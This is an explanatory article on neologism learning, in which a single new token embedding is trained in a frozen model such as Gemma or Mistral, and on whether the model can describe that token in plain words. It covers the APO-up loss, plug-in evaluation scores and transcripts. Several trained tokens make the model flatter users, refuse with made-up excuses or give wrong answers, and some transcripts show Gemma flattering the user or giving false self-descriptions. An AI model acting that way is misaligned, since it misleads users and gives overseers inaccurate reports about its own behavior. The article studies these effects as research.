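# Can language models put the meaning of a newly learned token into words?

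## How a model is taught a new word, and what explaining it would mean

Neologism learning is a method for adding a neologism, or newly coined word, to the vocabulary of a trained language model. Researchers create a new vocabulary entry, show the model many examples of the answers the word should bring about, and adjust only the numbers that represent that entry. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed the method as a way for people and models to exchange concepts that have no name yet. Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, reported their surprise that a model asked what a new word meant could often give a usable description in plain English, although no training example had contained one. They named this self-verbalization. How far to trust such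 descriptions depends on what the model has learned about the word, and so on the details of the training.

### Tokens, embeddings and frozen parameters

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that may be whole words or fragments of words, taken from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For each token the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in the input. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B, the model on which Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. When a prompt contains "accurate", the model receives the embedding for that token, not the word's letters. Its layers combine this embedding with those of the surrounding tokens to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The model writes by picking one, adding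 it to the text and repeating the process.

A model's parameters are its embeddings and the numbers inside its layers. Training changes them by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and the training program repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Neologism learning freezes every parameter except the new token's embedding, meaning that training leaves the others unchanged.

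A prompt without the new token therefore runs through exactly the old model. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this. Park and colleagues compared their tokens with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA adjusted 3,407,872 numbers for the same task and altered the model's answers to every prompt. Freezing the model also means that if it can describe its new word, it does so by applying abilities it already had to one new list of numbers, which is all that training added.

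### Why add a word at all

The position paper starts from the stated premise that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. Its example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players found the move surprising, and it may reflect a general pattern that has no human name. Hewitt and colleagues recount that Schut and co-workers extracted patterns of this kind from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, so people can learn at least some of these concepts.

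If a machine's concepts differ from ours, existing words for them can mislead. In 2017 OpenAI described a single unit in a network, later known as the sentiment neuron, whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text. That name can lead readers to assume that the machine's category is the same as their own. The position paper recommends a new word as a reminder that the two probably differ systematically. Users can also put a new word in a sentence, negate it or combine it with other words, which is harder to do with an intervention on the model's internal activity.

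Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing vocabulary is enough, since a sufficiently long English description can capture any machine concept. They accept much of this. A description may well exist for every concept, though possibly a cumbersome one, but a word is shorter and can combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat". Self-verbalization depends on that concession, because a model can explain its new word in English only if English can express the concept at least roughly. The paper's title suggests otherwise, and on a strict reading every self-description would fall short. Another objection is that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite because they think superhuman systems will grasp things that people do not, but neither side has measurements to support its view.

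The paper's experiments were small and used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. To create a token for the model's notion of a good answer, the researchers had Gemma rate its own responses and trained the token to favor the ones it rated highest. They then inferred the token's meaning from its effects. With the new token in place of "good", a request for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe produced effusive prose, and a request for an "extremely not good" one produced a refusal. Over 50 samples each, Gemma's average rating of its own answers was 3.8 out of 5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, a modest difference. The later study added the step of asking the model itself what the token meant.

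### The training, step by step

That study uses Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model that follows instructions. The researchers add an entry to the vocabulary and a matching column to the embedding table. They fill the column with a copy of the embedding of an existing word, chosen to be unrelated to the concept, though this choice still leaves traces in some of the model's explanations. The model receives only the numbers in the column, so a label such as "~short" is just for human readers.

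Next they take an ordinary question and append the sentence "Give me a ~short answer." Each such prompt comes with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that lacks it, which is usually similar to what the model would have written anyway. In an example from Park and colleagues, the question is whether brain cells can move over long distances. The chosen response is two sentences long, and the rejected one is about 500 words. Gradient descent then changes only the new column to make the chosen response more probable after the prompt.

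No prompt in the training set explains the word. An instruction such as "flatter the user" goes only to a separate, stronger model that writes the examples, and the new token takes its place in the prompts on which Gemma trains. Nor can Gemma write the token, because its output still ranges over the old vocabulary alone. It meets the word only as a reader. (Park and colleagues did leave their model free to produce its new tokens.)

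### The loss

The researchers could simply have raised the probability of the chosen responses, and they tried that. They got better results with a loss named APO-up, which also uses the rejected responses. In the form that Park and colleagues give, it is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_{\theta} - \Delta_{\theta_0}\big]\Big) \;-\; \log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log p_{\theta}(y_c \mid x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_c \mid x)\big]\Big),
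$$

$$
\text{with}\quad \Delta_{\theta} = \log p_{\theta}(y_c \mid x) - \log p_{\theta}(y_r \mid x).
$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen response and *y_r* the rejected one, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the whole response after that prompt. The subscript θ marks the current model, and θ₀ the model before training began. The quantity Δ measures how strongly a model favors the chosen response over the rejected one. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so −log σ(*z*) is close to 0 when *z* is large and positive, about 0.69 when *z* is 0, and grows as *z* becomes more negative. The constant β sets how quickly this value changes; Park and colleagues used 0.2, as did the position paper.

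The first half of the formula is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. It rewards the model for favoring the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than it did before training. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that this loss can fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one drops further. This happened in the position paper's early experiments, where both probabilities sank and the generated text deteriorated badly. The second half of the formula, the anchor, prevents this by rewarding the model for making the chosen response more probable than it was before training.

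Suppose, for example, that training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. With β at 0.2, the DPO half of the loss is about 0.05 and the anchor is about 0.13. If training instead lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 25, the gap between them still widens by 15, so the DPO half is still about 0.05, but the anchor rises to about 2.13.

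Anyone reimplementing the method will find a plus sign in both the October 2025 preprint by Hewitt and colleagues and the position paper where the formula above subtracts Δ for the original model. The plus sign looks like a misprint, because the position paper describes the change relative to the original likelihood ratio, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues define DPO with the subtraction. The practical effect is limited because the original model is fixed, so the sign affects how much weight each pair receives during training but not the direction of the push.

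The choice of loss matters more for some concepts than for others. Hewitt and colleagues score a token by how much of the gap it closes between the model's default behavior (0%) and the level of the training examples (100%). Across the seven concepts listed below, tokens trained with APO-up averaged 92%, while tokens trained on the probability of the chosen responses alone averaged 70%. Most of the difference came from a few concepts, such as heavy use of the word "like", where the scores were 103% and 30%. For single-sentence answers, the two losses scored the same.

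### Seven concepts

The questions came from LIMA, a collection of varied questions and instructions. Hewitt and colleagues sampled 700 of them three times each to get 2,100 training pairs per concept, and kept 100 other questions for testing. The table shows the instructions they gave the stronger model for writing the chosen responses, the starting word, and the average scores of Gemma's default answers and of the training examples. A Gemini model graded the last three concepts from 1 to 10.

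| Concept | Instruction for writing the examples | Starting word | Measure | Default | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | be as verbose as possible | accurate | words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 |
| Short | be as concise as possible | accurate | words | 787.1 | 90.1 |
| Single sentence | answer in one sentence, without commentary | accurate | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 |
| Frequent "like" | use the word "like" as much as possible | single | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% |
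| Flattery | flatter the user as much as possible | single | grade | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Refusal | refuse, with a made-up excuse | single | grade | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Wrong answers | give an incorrect or fatally flawed answer | single | grade | 1.3 | 7.6 |

All seven are human concepts, and each began as an English instruction. They are therefore an easy case for self-verbalization, since a short, correct description exists, and readers can check the model's answer against the original instruction. The study also trained tokens on five topics, such as references to islands or payments, from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. Only one of the study's concepts came from a machine, namely answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) has since applied the idea to teaching models new skills.

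The training pairs can differ in more than the instructed respect, however, because a stronger model wrote the chosen responses while the rejected ones are Gemma's defaults. The two may also differ in tone, layout or phrasing, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed that a model trained with this type of loss will learn from any difference between them. A token trained on concise answers may therefore have acquired a narrower or stranger meaning than "concise", and an odd description of it might be more faithful than the expected one.

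### What explaining the word would mean

The method is based on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning is given by the contexts in which it occurs. Hewitt and colleagues take this hypothesis from the linguist J. R. Firth. People learn most of their vocabulary this way, without definitions. For the new token, the relevant context is the kind of answer that follows it, and the training set contains thousands of such answers.

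In the basic set-up, the token occurs in only one sentence, "Give me a ~short answer", so it might satisfy the loss by working as a switch that turns a behavior on. According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers first asked for synonyms to find out whether the token acts as a word or as a binary flag. There is some evidence that it acts as a word. For five of the concepts, tokens trained on the single sentence closed 101% of the gap when the test used the same sentence, 75% when it also used other phrasings, and 52% when prompts asked for two concepts at once. Training on sixteen different phrasings, six of them negated, raised the figure for varied phrasings to 96% and the figure for two concepts to 76%. So the basic tokens work less well in new sentences, and a question like "What are some synonyms for ~short?" is quite unlike the training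 sentence. The tokens' vectors can also become unlike those of ordinary words. Hewitt and colleagues saw some grow unusually large in training and tried an extra penalty to limit their size.

Suppose that the model answers such a question all the same, and that the answer reads well. Three separate questions remain.

- **Accuracy.** Would a human reader who knows the training examples accept the description as true of them?
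- **Effect.** Does the description cause the same behavior as the token? Hewitt and colleagues test this by putting the description into the prompt in the token's place, which they call plug-in evaluation.
- **Origin.** Does the description come from what the token learned, or has the model arrived at it by another route?

An accurate description of a behavior may not produce it. In the position paper, the authors asked their small Gemma model in ordinary English for answers of 600 to 1,000 words, but its answers to the test questions never reached that length. When they replaced the word "ensure" in the request with a trained token, many did. Conversely, a phrase can trigger the behavior for reasons that no human reader would recognize as its meaning.

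Origin is the hardest of the three to check, because a description can be true and effective without coming from the learned meaning. The model may instead have drawn it from the starting word, the wording of the question, or the text it has just produced. For example, a token that makes every answer flattering will also make the answer about the token flattering, and the model may then describe the compliments it has just written. Telling these sources apart takes a comparison, such as asking the model the same question without the token, or with the starting word in its place.

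## Testing a model's explanation by putting it in place of the word

Plug-in evaluation directly tests whether a description has the same effect as the token it replaces. Hewitt and colleagues (ICLR 2026) proposed it because a model's description of a new word might be unrelated to the word or made up.

### Two ways of asking

The simpler request is for synonyms. The researchers' prompt opens with the request, for example "Before you answer, give a list of 5 synonyms for ~short". A filler sentence may follow, such as a remark that the user wants to understand the model's behavior. The prompt ends with the training sentence, "Give me a ~short answer", so that the token has the effect it acquired in training. The researchers also write the first words of Gemma's reply, announcing a list of five synonyms, and let the model continue. This gets Gemma to answer the request without steering it toward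 any particular word. For the long-text token, Gemma continued with "detailed", "extensive", "lengthy", "prolific", "voluminous" and several more.

A single word can convey only limited information, so Hewitt and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire of twelve questions, with four requests in three wordings each. The requests were for synonyms, for a description of what ~short responses are, for the sentiment with which the model would respond, and for an honest description of the coming answer that would produce the same behavior if used as an instruction. Each request appeared once on its own, once with the remark about understanding the model's behavior, and once with a remark about understanding it as a language model. Here too the researchers supplied the start of every reply, and some of these openings are leading. On the sentiment question, Gemma had to continue from "I'll use a very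 ~short tone that", which presupposes that the token names a tone.

They then asked Gemma nearly the same questions without the token and gave both sets of answers to Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, which condensed them into one instruction. The answers without the token presumably helped Gemini separate what was particular to the token from how Gemma always talks about itself. They condensed the answers because not every question produced a useful one for every token. The long description therefore measures how much usable information the twelve answers contain together, but Gemma never wrote it in that form, and the larger model may have added something of its own.

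Each condensed instruction is about a paragraph long. The one for short answers requires "exceptionally concise and direct" responses with no opinions or sympathy, and just a number wherever a number will do. The one for flattery requires the model to compliment the user's intelligence or curiosity, describe its own behavior with at least three superlatives, and express delight at being able to help. The superlatives would have the model praise itself, but the original instruction was only to flatter the user.

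### The substitution and its score

To test a synonym, the researchers put it in the token's place in the training sentence, so that "Give me a ~short answer" becomes "Give me a precise answer". The result is sometimes bad English, as in "Give me a statement answer". To test a long description, they give Gemma the condensed instruction instead of the token. They then measure Gemma's answers with the same counts and grades they used for the token, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the grader.

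Counts and grades have different units, so the researchers convert each one to a share of the gap closed:

$$
\text{gap closed} = \frac{s - d}{e - d}
$$

Here *s* is the average score of the answers under test, *d* is the average for Gemma's default answers, and *e* is the average for the training examples. The formula also works for concepts that lower the measure, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative.

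Take "statement", a synonym that Gemma gave for the single-sentence token. Gemma's default answers average 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2. Asked for "a statement answer", Gemma wrote 7.0 sentences on average:

$$
\frac{7.0 - 42.9}{1.2 - 42.9} = \frac{-35.9}{-41.7} \approx 86\%
$$

For the long-text token, Gemma offered "detailed". Its default answers average 778.0 words and the training examples 1,511.7, but a request for "a detailed answer" produced only 733.1 words:

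$$
\frac{733.1 - 778.0}{1511.7 - 778.0} = \frac{-44.9}{733.7} \approx -6\%
$$

The negative sign means that the answers moved slightly the wrong way. Scores can also exceed 100%. The condensed description of the wrong-answer token raised the average grade for wrongness from 1.3 to 9.3, while the training examples had reached only 7.6:

$$
\frac{9.3 - 1.3}{7.6 - 1.3} = \frac{8.0}{6.3} \approx 127\%
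$$

### Results for the seven concepts

The table gives the scores that Hewitt and colleagues report. "First synonym" is the word Gemma offered most often, and "best synonym" is the highest-scoring word it offered.

| Concept | Token | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% (detailed) | 24% (voluminous) |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% (exact) | 58% (identical) |
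| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% (solitary) | 5% (single) |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% (unmatched) | 33% (unparalleled) |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% (ineffective) | 44% (nonfunctional) |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% (small) | 24% (tiny) |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The −1% for "detailed" conflicts with the −6% worked out above. The preprint lists 733.1 words for the synonym in one place and 773 in another, which looks like a one-digit typo. The difference hardly affects the averages.

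On average, the long descriptions come close to matching the tokens' effect, and for four of the concepts they come very close. Gemma wrote 1,046 words with the long-text token and 1,061 with its description, and 1.9 sentences with the single-sentence token and 2.1 with its description. For short answers and flattery, the token and description scores are within five points of each other. These are good results, given that the descriptions were assembled from the answers of a model that had never seen the concepts explained.

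The description of the "like" token did much worse. "Like" made up 9.3% of the words in Gemma's answers with the token, but only 3.1% with the description, which is still ten times the default rate of 0.3%. The description was less effective because, although it mentions informal fillers such as "like", much of it concerns a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward manner, short sentences and isolated thoughts, none of which appeared in the instruction behind the training examples. A person who knew that instruction would discard the irrelevant parts, but Gemma had to follow the whole description.

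The wrong-answer description also raises the 83% average, because its score above 100% offsets lower scores elsewhere. Capping every score at 100% lowers the average to 78% for the descriptions and 90% for the tokens. Three of the seven descriptions differ from their tokens by about 20 points or more, two scoring lower and one higher.

Single words did far worse. Of the fifty synonyms the study lists across the seven concepts, only five closed more than half the gap. Four of those belong to the single-sentence token ("statement", "assertion", "text" and "declaration"). Without that concept, the average for the first synonym drops from 25% to 15%. The 39% for the best synonym also overstates how well single words would work in practice, because the researchers could identify the best word only by scoring all of them against the training data. Someone asking a model about an unfamiliar token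 would not have that data to choose with.

### Why a true description can score low

For a token that makes answers long, "detailed" scored −6% and "lengthy" scored 13%, even though most people would accept both as descriptions. "Comprehensive" scored slightly below zero, and the best of the eight synonyms, "voluminous", reached 24%. Gemma also reached 24% with "tiny" for a token that makes answers wrong, although "tiny" does not mean "wrong". The test therefore does not rank descriptions by how true they are.

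Part of the reason is that Gemma's default answers to the test questions are already long and detailed, at 778 words, so a polite request for detail changes little. The other part is that the long-text token itself closes only 36% of the gap. A stronger model wrote the training examples, and perhaps a model of Gemma's size can't easily write 1,500 words, or one vector can't make it do so. In either case, a perfect description of what the token does would score 36%, so descriptions of this token should be judged against that figure rather than 100%.

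Dividing a description's effect by the token's effect is a fairer comparison than dividing it by the effect seen in the training examples. For the long-text token, the published raw scores then give 105% for the condensed description, 65% for "voluminous", 36% for "lengthy" and −17% for "detailed". Results for the other six concepts hardly change, because their tokens' effects are within a few points of those seen in the training examples. Dividing by the token's effect tests whether the description explains the token, while dividing by the effect in the training examples tests whether it recovers the concept the researchers had in mind.

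Neither shows how well the best possible description would have done. To measure that, the researchers would have had to give Gemma the original English instruction, such as "Be as verbose as possible", and score the result the same way. Their October 2025 preprint has no such figure for the seven concepts. If Gemma had closed only 40% of the gap with the original instruction, then 39% with its own description would be nearly as good. If it had closed 90%, the same 39% would mean the description had lost most of the content.

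In a separate experiment on five of the concepts, Hewitt and colleagues put ten training examples into the prompt, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and told the model to infer the new word's meaning from them. Gemma, a small model, closed 46% of the gap on average with the examples, against 87% with the condensed descriptions of the same five tokens. The descriptions did better on all five concepts. Even the weak description of "like" closed 32%, against 13% for the examples. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro did much better than Gemma with the same examples, closing 96% and 86% overall, but they managed only 41% and 40% on the wrong answers concept, where Gemma's description scored 127%.

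### Why a wrong or partial description can score high

The 127% is the clearest warning in the results that a high score doesn't mean a description is accurate. A typical training example for this token would be a normal-looking answer with false content. Gemini's condensed description instead calls for a tone that is either enthusiastic and confused or unhelpful and brief, and for answers that are often one randomly chosen word or a random string of characters, whatever the question. A grader judging only how wrong an answer is would give a random string close to the highest score. The token scored 7.8 out of 10, almost the same as the training examples, and the description scored 9.3.

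The higher grade thus counts against the description as an explanation, because Gemma behaved differently with the description than with the token. That difference happened to raise the score, so the description ranks best of the seven by score alone.

Something similar probably explains the 76% for refusal. That instruction describes a rigid, detached persona that gives vague or truncated replies and sometimes odd symbols. It never tells Gemma to decline the question or offer an excuse, as the training examples did. It also opens with a condition about prompts that contain the "neologism" placeholder, which is left over from how the researchers presented the transcripts to Gemini. A grader using a scale of 1 to 10, with no instruction to look for an excuse, could still give evasive or symbolic replies high marks for refusal.

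Word and sentence counts have a different weakness. The formula gives every word of difference the same weight, so it is coarse for short answers. The training examples for these averaged 90.1 words, and Gemma wrote 54.0 words with the token and 22.6 with the description. A 23-word answer usually has no room for an explanation, which a 90-word answer can include. But on a gap of 697 words, the difference between them amounts to ten points, and the description scores 110%. The same coarseness makes "statement" look better than it is, because its 86% corresponds to seven sentences, far from a single-sentence answer.

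A measure with several parts would catch some of these cases, and Hewitt and colleagues used one elsewhere in the same study. For the five AxBench topics, Gemini-2.5-Pro marked each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, how fluent the answer was and how well it followed the user's request. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which low marks pull down sharply and which is 0 if any mark is 0. A random string would get 0 for fluency and so 0 overall. The separate marks also revealed a weakness that a single score would have hidden. The payments token earned full marks for the concept but only 1.56 for following the request, so its overall score was 1.54, compared with 1.72 for answers to the plain English description of the topic.

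For the AxBench topics, Gemma itself wrote the training examples from an English description of the concept, so the researchers know what that description achieves in that model. These topics would therefore also have supplied the missing ceiling, but the researchers report no plug-in scores for the five tokens. All the evidence on descriptions comes from the seven simple concepts, each scored on a single measure.

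### The missing comparison

If the flattery description raises the flattery grade to 8.5, it may have captured something specific to the flattery token. To check, we can put the description of a different token in its place. For example, if the refusal description scored almost as well on wrong answers as the wrong-answer description does, the wrong-answer description's high score would show only that any strange instruction makes Gemma's answers look wrong.

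Hewitt and colleagues report no test of this kind in the preprint. It would have taken little extra work, since scoring seven descriptions on seven measures gives 49 scores, and they already had the seven that pair a description with its own measure. Some of the other 42 would probably be high. An answer of 22.6 words is probably only one or two sentences long, so the description for short answers should do well on the single-sentence measure. The wrong-answer description allows Gemma to refuse to engage with the question, and a single random word is also a short answer. For pairs like these, the test cannot distinguish a description of the right token from a description of a similar one. High scores for the matching pairs and low scores for the rest would have supported a stronger claim than the present results do.

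A second control would use an instruction condensed only from the answers that Gemma gave to the questionnaire without the token. Gemini received those answers only alongside the others. This control would show how far Gemma's ordinary way of describing itself already moves each score.

The synonym results include some accidental controls. "Accurate" was the starting word for the short-text token, and it also appeared in Gemma's list of synonyms for that token, so the researchers scored it like any other. Asking for "an accurate answer" cut the average length to 597 words, closing 27% of the gap, although accuracy has no obvious connection with length. The first synonym, "exact", scored 36%, which is only 9 percentage points higher. The score for an unrelated word differs between concepts. For the single-sentence token, "record" scored 0%, so an arbitrary word in the sentence does not always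 shorten Gemma's answers. For refusal, the unrelated words "element", "component", "part", "unit" and "segment" scored between 1% and 9%, well below the 44% for "nonfunctional". The synonyms for refusal therefore have better support than those for short answers, although their scores are lower on average.

### How far the results reach

All of these scores come from one small model. A larger model might describe its tokens better because it has a better command of language, or it might fit the training examples in ways that are harder to put into words. The study can't show which is more likely. It is also limited by the number of concepts and descriptions it tests. Each concept has one condensed instruction and an average over the test questions, with no margin of error, so differences of a few points mean little. As a rough indication of the noise, Gemma's default answers average 778.0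 words in the data for the long-text token and 787.1 in the data for the short-text token, although the model received no special request in either case.

The formula may also combine scores from different sets of questions. The default and example scores appear to come from the training questions, while the researchers scored the tokens on 100 others. If those were easier or harder to answer briefly, some of the measured gap would come from the questions, not the prompt. This can't explain the large effects, such as a fall from 787 words to 23, but it could matter for synonyms that score 10% or less.

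Google's models also had several roles in the test. Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the descriptions, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded three of the seven concepts. Models from one family may have similar criteria for flattering or wrong answers, so an instruction written by one could lead to answers that another scores more highly. This problem does not affect the concepts scored by counting. They include both the best result for self-verbalization (98% for single sentences, where the token also scored 98%) and the worst (32% for "like"), so the main pattern of the results does not depend on the graders.

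The choice of concepts is the more serious restriction, because particular words mark several of them, such as praise in flattering answers or "like" in answers that overuse it. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the first author writes that the conditions under which such descriptions appear are still unknown, and he asks whether they become less likely for tasks that depend less on vocabulary. One candidate for such a test is the study's token for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. No one wrote an English instruction for that concept, so a working description of it would have told the researchers something new. They measured how well the token controls Gemma, alone and together with tokens for short answers and for answers with many numbers. On its own it succeeded in 67% of cases, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples.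 They report no plug-in score for a description of it.

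## What the model's answers say when read in full

Hewitt and colleagues scored condensed instructions, which are Gemini's summaries of what Gemma wrote, and a summary can hide how much Gemma's answers disagree. For four of the seven tokens (single sentence, wrong answers, "like" and flattery), they also publish Gemma's own replies to all twelve questions. They quote a few of these replies in their main text and make one remark about the "like" token, but they don't analyze the rest. The comparisons below, including those with the starting words, are therefore inferences from the published transcripts, and only the one about "like" is the researchers' own.

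### Twelve replies for each of four tokens

Three of the twelve questions ask for synonyms. The table summarizes the other nine, which ask what the responses are like, what tone Gemma will use, and what instruction would cause the behavior.

| Token | What the responses are | Tone | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | One complete sentence, all three times; once also an exact quote | Direct and factual | One factual statement; twice, a quote from earlier in the conversation |
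| Wrong answers | Truncated, incoherent, or without understanding of the prompt | Enthusiastic but confused; twice, friendly and helpful | Pick random words from a list; explain how to build a self-aware AI at home; play a philosophical chatbot |
| "Like" | A focus on one element or one thought | Enthusiastic, goofy, patient | Play an earnest, helpful or honest AI |
| Flattery | Robotic and formal; twice, witty and evasive | Warm and admiring of the user's intellect | Play a brilliant, insightful AI |

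Gemma described the single-sentence token best. In one reply it wrote that such responses are "expressed in exactly one sentence" and have no introductory phrases. This matches the original instruction, which told the stronger model to write nothing before or after the sentence. All three descriptions run to several sentences, so Gemma was describing a behavior it was not showing. These replies are the best evidence in the transcripts that a description can come from what the token learned. However, Gemma also wrote of exact quotes, responses that stay the same every time, and repeating an earlier part of the conversation, and the original instruction does not mention quotation.

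The replies about wrong answers are harder to judge. Hewitt and colleagues interpret one of them, which mentions "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", as a description of incorrect answers. That reply came closest, but Gemma did not call the answers false or incorrect in any of the twelve replies. It described missing words, misspellings and random characters instead. These are signs of a garbled answer, and a wrong answer such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" can have none of them.

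This token raises a problem that the others do not. It makes Gemma answer questions wrongly, which should include questions about the token itself. When Gemma called its tone "friendly and helpful" and promised informative answers, it gave a false description, as the token should make it do. The token clearly affected other replies. In one, Gemma listed five words for "small" as synonyms, then announced that the answer was "big". In another, it presented a very big spoon as its discovery for measuring the water in a glass. A false self-description may therefore mean that Gemma has no access to the token's meaning, or that the token is having its intended effect. Gemma may also describe its tone this way without the token. Its answers to the same questions without the token could show whether it does, but the researchers did not publish them.

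For the "like" token, no reply mentions the word "like" or any habit of overusing a word. Gemma described a way of answering that presents single ideas one at a time, with little connection between them. Yet its replies used "like" constantly. One reply about tone opens by promising to be "like, super enthusiastic and a little bit goofy".

Gemma's answers about the flattery token were more accurate when the question was about tone than when it was about meaning. When asked what such responses are, it once described stilted, overly formal speech with a consistently neutral tone, and twice described a game of wit that avoids a direct reply. When asked how it would respond, it described warmth, admiration and an acknowledgment of the user's exceptional intellect, which is a fair description of flattery. The instructions it wrote for this token flatter the AI assistant reading them, calling it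 brilliant and insightful, but none tells the assistant to praise the user.

### Traces of the starting word

Many of the odd elements in these replies seem to come from the token's starting word, whose embedding the researchers copied before training. The table shows each token's starting word beside all the synonyms that the study lists.

| Concept | Starting word | Gemma's synonyms | Closer to |
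|---|---|---|---|
| Long | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy, prolific, voluminous, comprehensive, laborious, prolonged | the concept |
| Short | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical, corresponding | the starting word |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text, citation, verbatim, assertion | both |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single, alone | the starting word |
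| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique, distinct, individual, unparalleled, unusual, unconventional, uncomplicated | both |
| Refusal | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient, nonfunctional, deficient, element, component, part, unit, segment | half to each |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini, micro | neither, clearly |

The lists for "like" and for short answers could have come from a thesaurus entry for the starting word, and each contains the starting word itself. The starting word's influence is less clear for short answers, because asking for an "accurate" or "exact" answer does shorten what Gemma writes. No similar effect explains the list for "like". One of Gemma's descriptions of the "like" token, about 100 words long, uses "single" eight times.

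The quotations in the single-sentence replies probably have the same origin, since "accurate" is close to "exact" and an exact repetition of someone's words is a quotation. In one reply, Gemma listed synonyms, then gave an example of an "accurate" answer and said the user had requested one, though the word "accurate" does not appear in the question. Gemma seems to have read the token, at least briefly, as the word it had been before training.

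The way training works makes such traces likely. The learned embedding is the starting embedding plus everything that training added to it:

$$
e_{\text{learned}} = e_{\text{start}} + \Delta
$$

Gradient descent changes the embedding only in directions that lower the loss, and the loss depends only on the responses that follow "Give me a ~like answer". Any part of the starting embedding that doesn't affect those responses therefore stays the same. A request for synonyms puts the token in a different sentence, where that part may strongly affect the model's answer.

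Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple found a related effect in object detection. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), they trained one to three vectors to help a frozen model find objects in aerial, industrial and medical images. They started each vector from the embedding of a blank space. Training improved the model's performance, but the vocabulary entries nearest to the vectors afterward were still close to those nearest at the start. The starting point also affected performance. On average across nine test sets, vectors that began as a space scored 12.4 on a detection measure from 0 to 100, and vectors that began as the word "detect" scored 9.6.

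However, the starting word can't be the only source of the synonyms. The long-text token also started as "accurate", but none of its eight synonyms concerns accuracy, and all except perhaps "prolific" and "laborious" could describe a long answer. The seven tokens started from only two words, yet no synonym appears in more than one list. If Gemma had simply described the starting word, the three "accurate" tokens would have received similar synonyms, and so would the four "single" tokens. Several lists seem to combine the starting word with the meaning learned in training. "Unmatched" and "unparalleled" turn the idea of "single" into praise, and "nonfunctional" describes a model that refuses to answer, while "component" and "unit" relate to "single".

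Park and colleagues report a second counterexample in another model, Mistral. They started both of their tokens from "general". For the short-answer token, Mistral gave synonyms such as "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct". For a token that makes answers suitable for young children, it gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". None of these words means "general". "Momentary" and "fleeting" are odd because they refer to a short time, while the examples taught short text. Training may have moved the token close to the ordinary word "short", which can describe time as well as text.

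It is unclear why the starting word left a strong trace in some tokens and none in others. The amount of training might matter. Hewitt and colleagues trained the tokens that used sixteen phrasings for about ten times as many steps as the basic tokens, which could have removed the trace, but the published transcripts appear to come from the basic tokens.

### Behavior that leaks into the description

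Each of the twelve questions ends with "Give me a ~like answer", the sentence used to train the token. Gemma therefore shows the behavior while describing it, and a reader can infer the concept from the behavior itself. Gemini-2.5-Flash read and summarized the replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that its summary for "like" may reflect Gemma's frequent use of the word rather than any description.

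The transcripts support this. The condensed instruction for "like" recommends informal fillers such as "like" and "you know?" and the phrase "like, a little bit". No reply describes fillers, but one reply about tone repeats "like, a little bit" over and over, and two replies about synonyms contain "you know?". Other parts of the instruction, including the focus on individual elements and the solitary tone, come from Gemma's descriptions and have nothing to do with the concept. So the useful part of the instruction came from Gemini's observations of Gemma's behavior, and the misleading part came from Gemma's descriptions of itself.

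The pattern for flattery is similar, but the score is much higher. The condensed instruction begins by telling the model to compliment the user's intelligence, curiosity or question. Gemma constantly gave such compliments but never stated that instruction, although its replies about tone come close. In one reply it defined the responses as playful evasion and then called the user's question "fantastic and insightful". When another question mentioned language models, Gemma addressed the user as an impressive language model with unrivaled processing speed. A reader who ignored every claim in these replies would still identify the concept within a few lines. The success of the flattery description in plug-in evaluation is therefore weak evidence that Gemma can define the token.

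The wording of the questions also reappears in Gemma's answers and Gemini's summaries. The last three questions ask Gemma to be "honest and introspective", and for the "like" token it proposed an instruction to act as an "honest and introspective language model". Gemini then included "introspective" in its description of the tone, and its summary for flattery has an instruction to emphasize the model's capacity for introspection. Gemini kept these phrases even though it also had Gemma's answers without the token for comparison.

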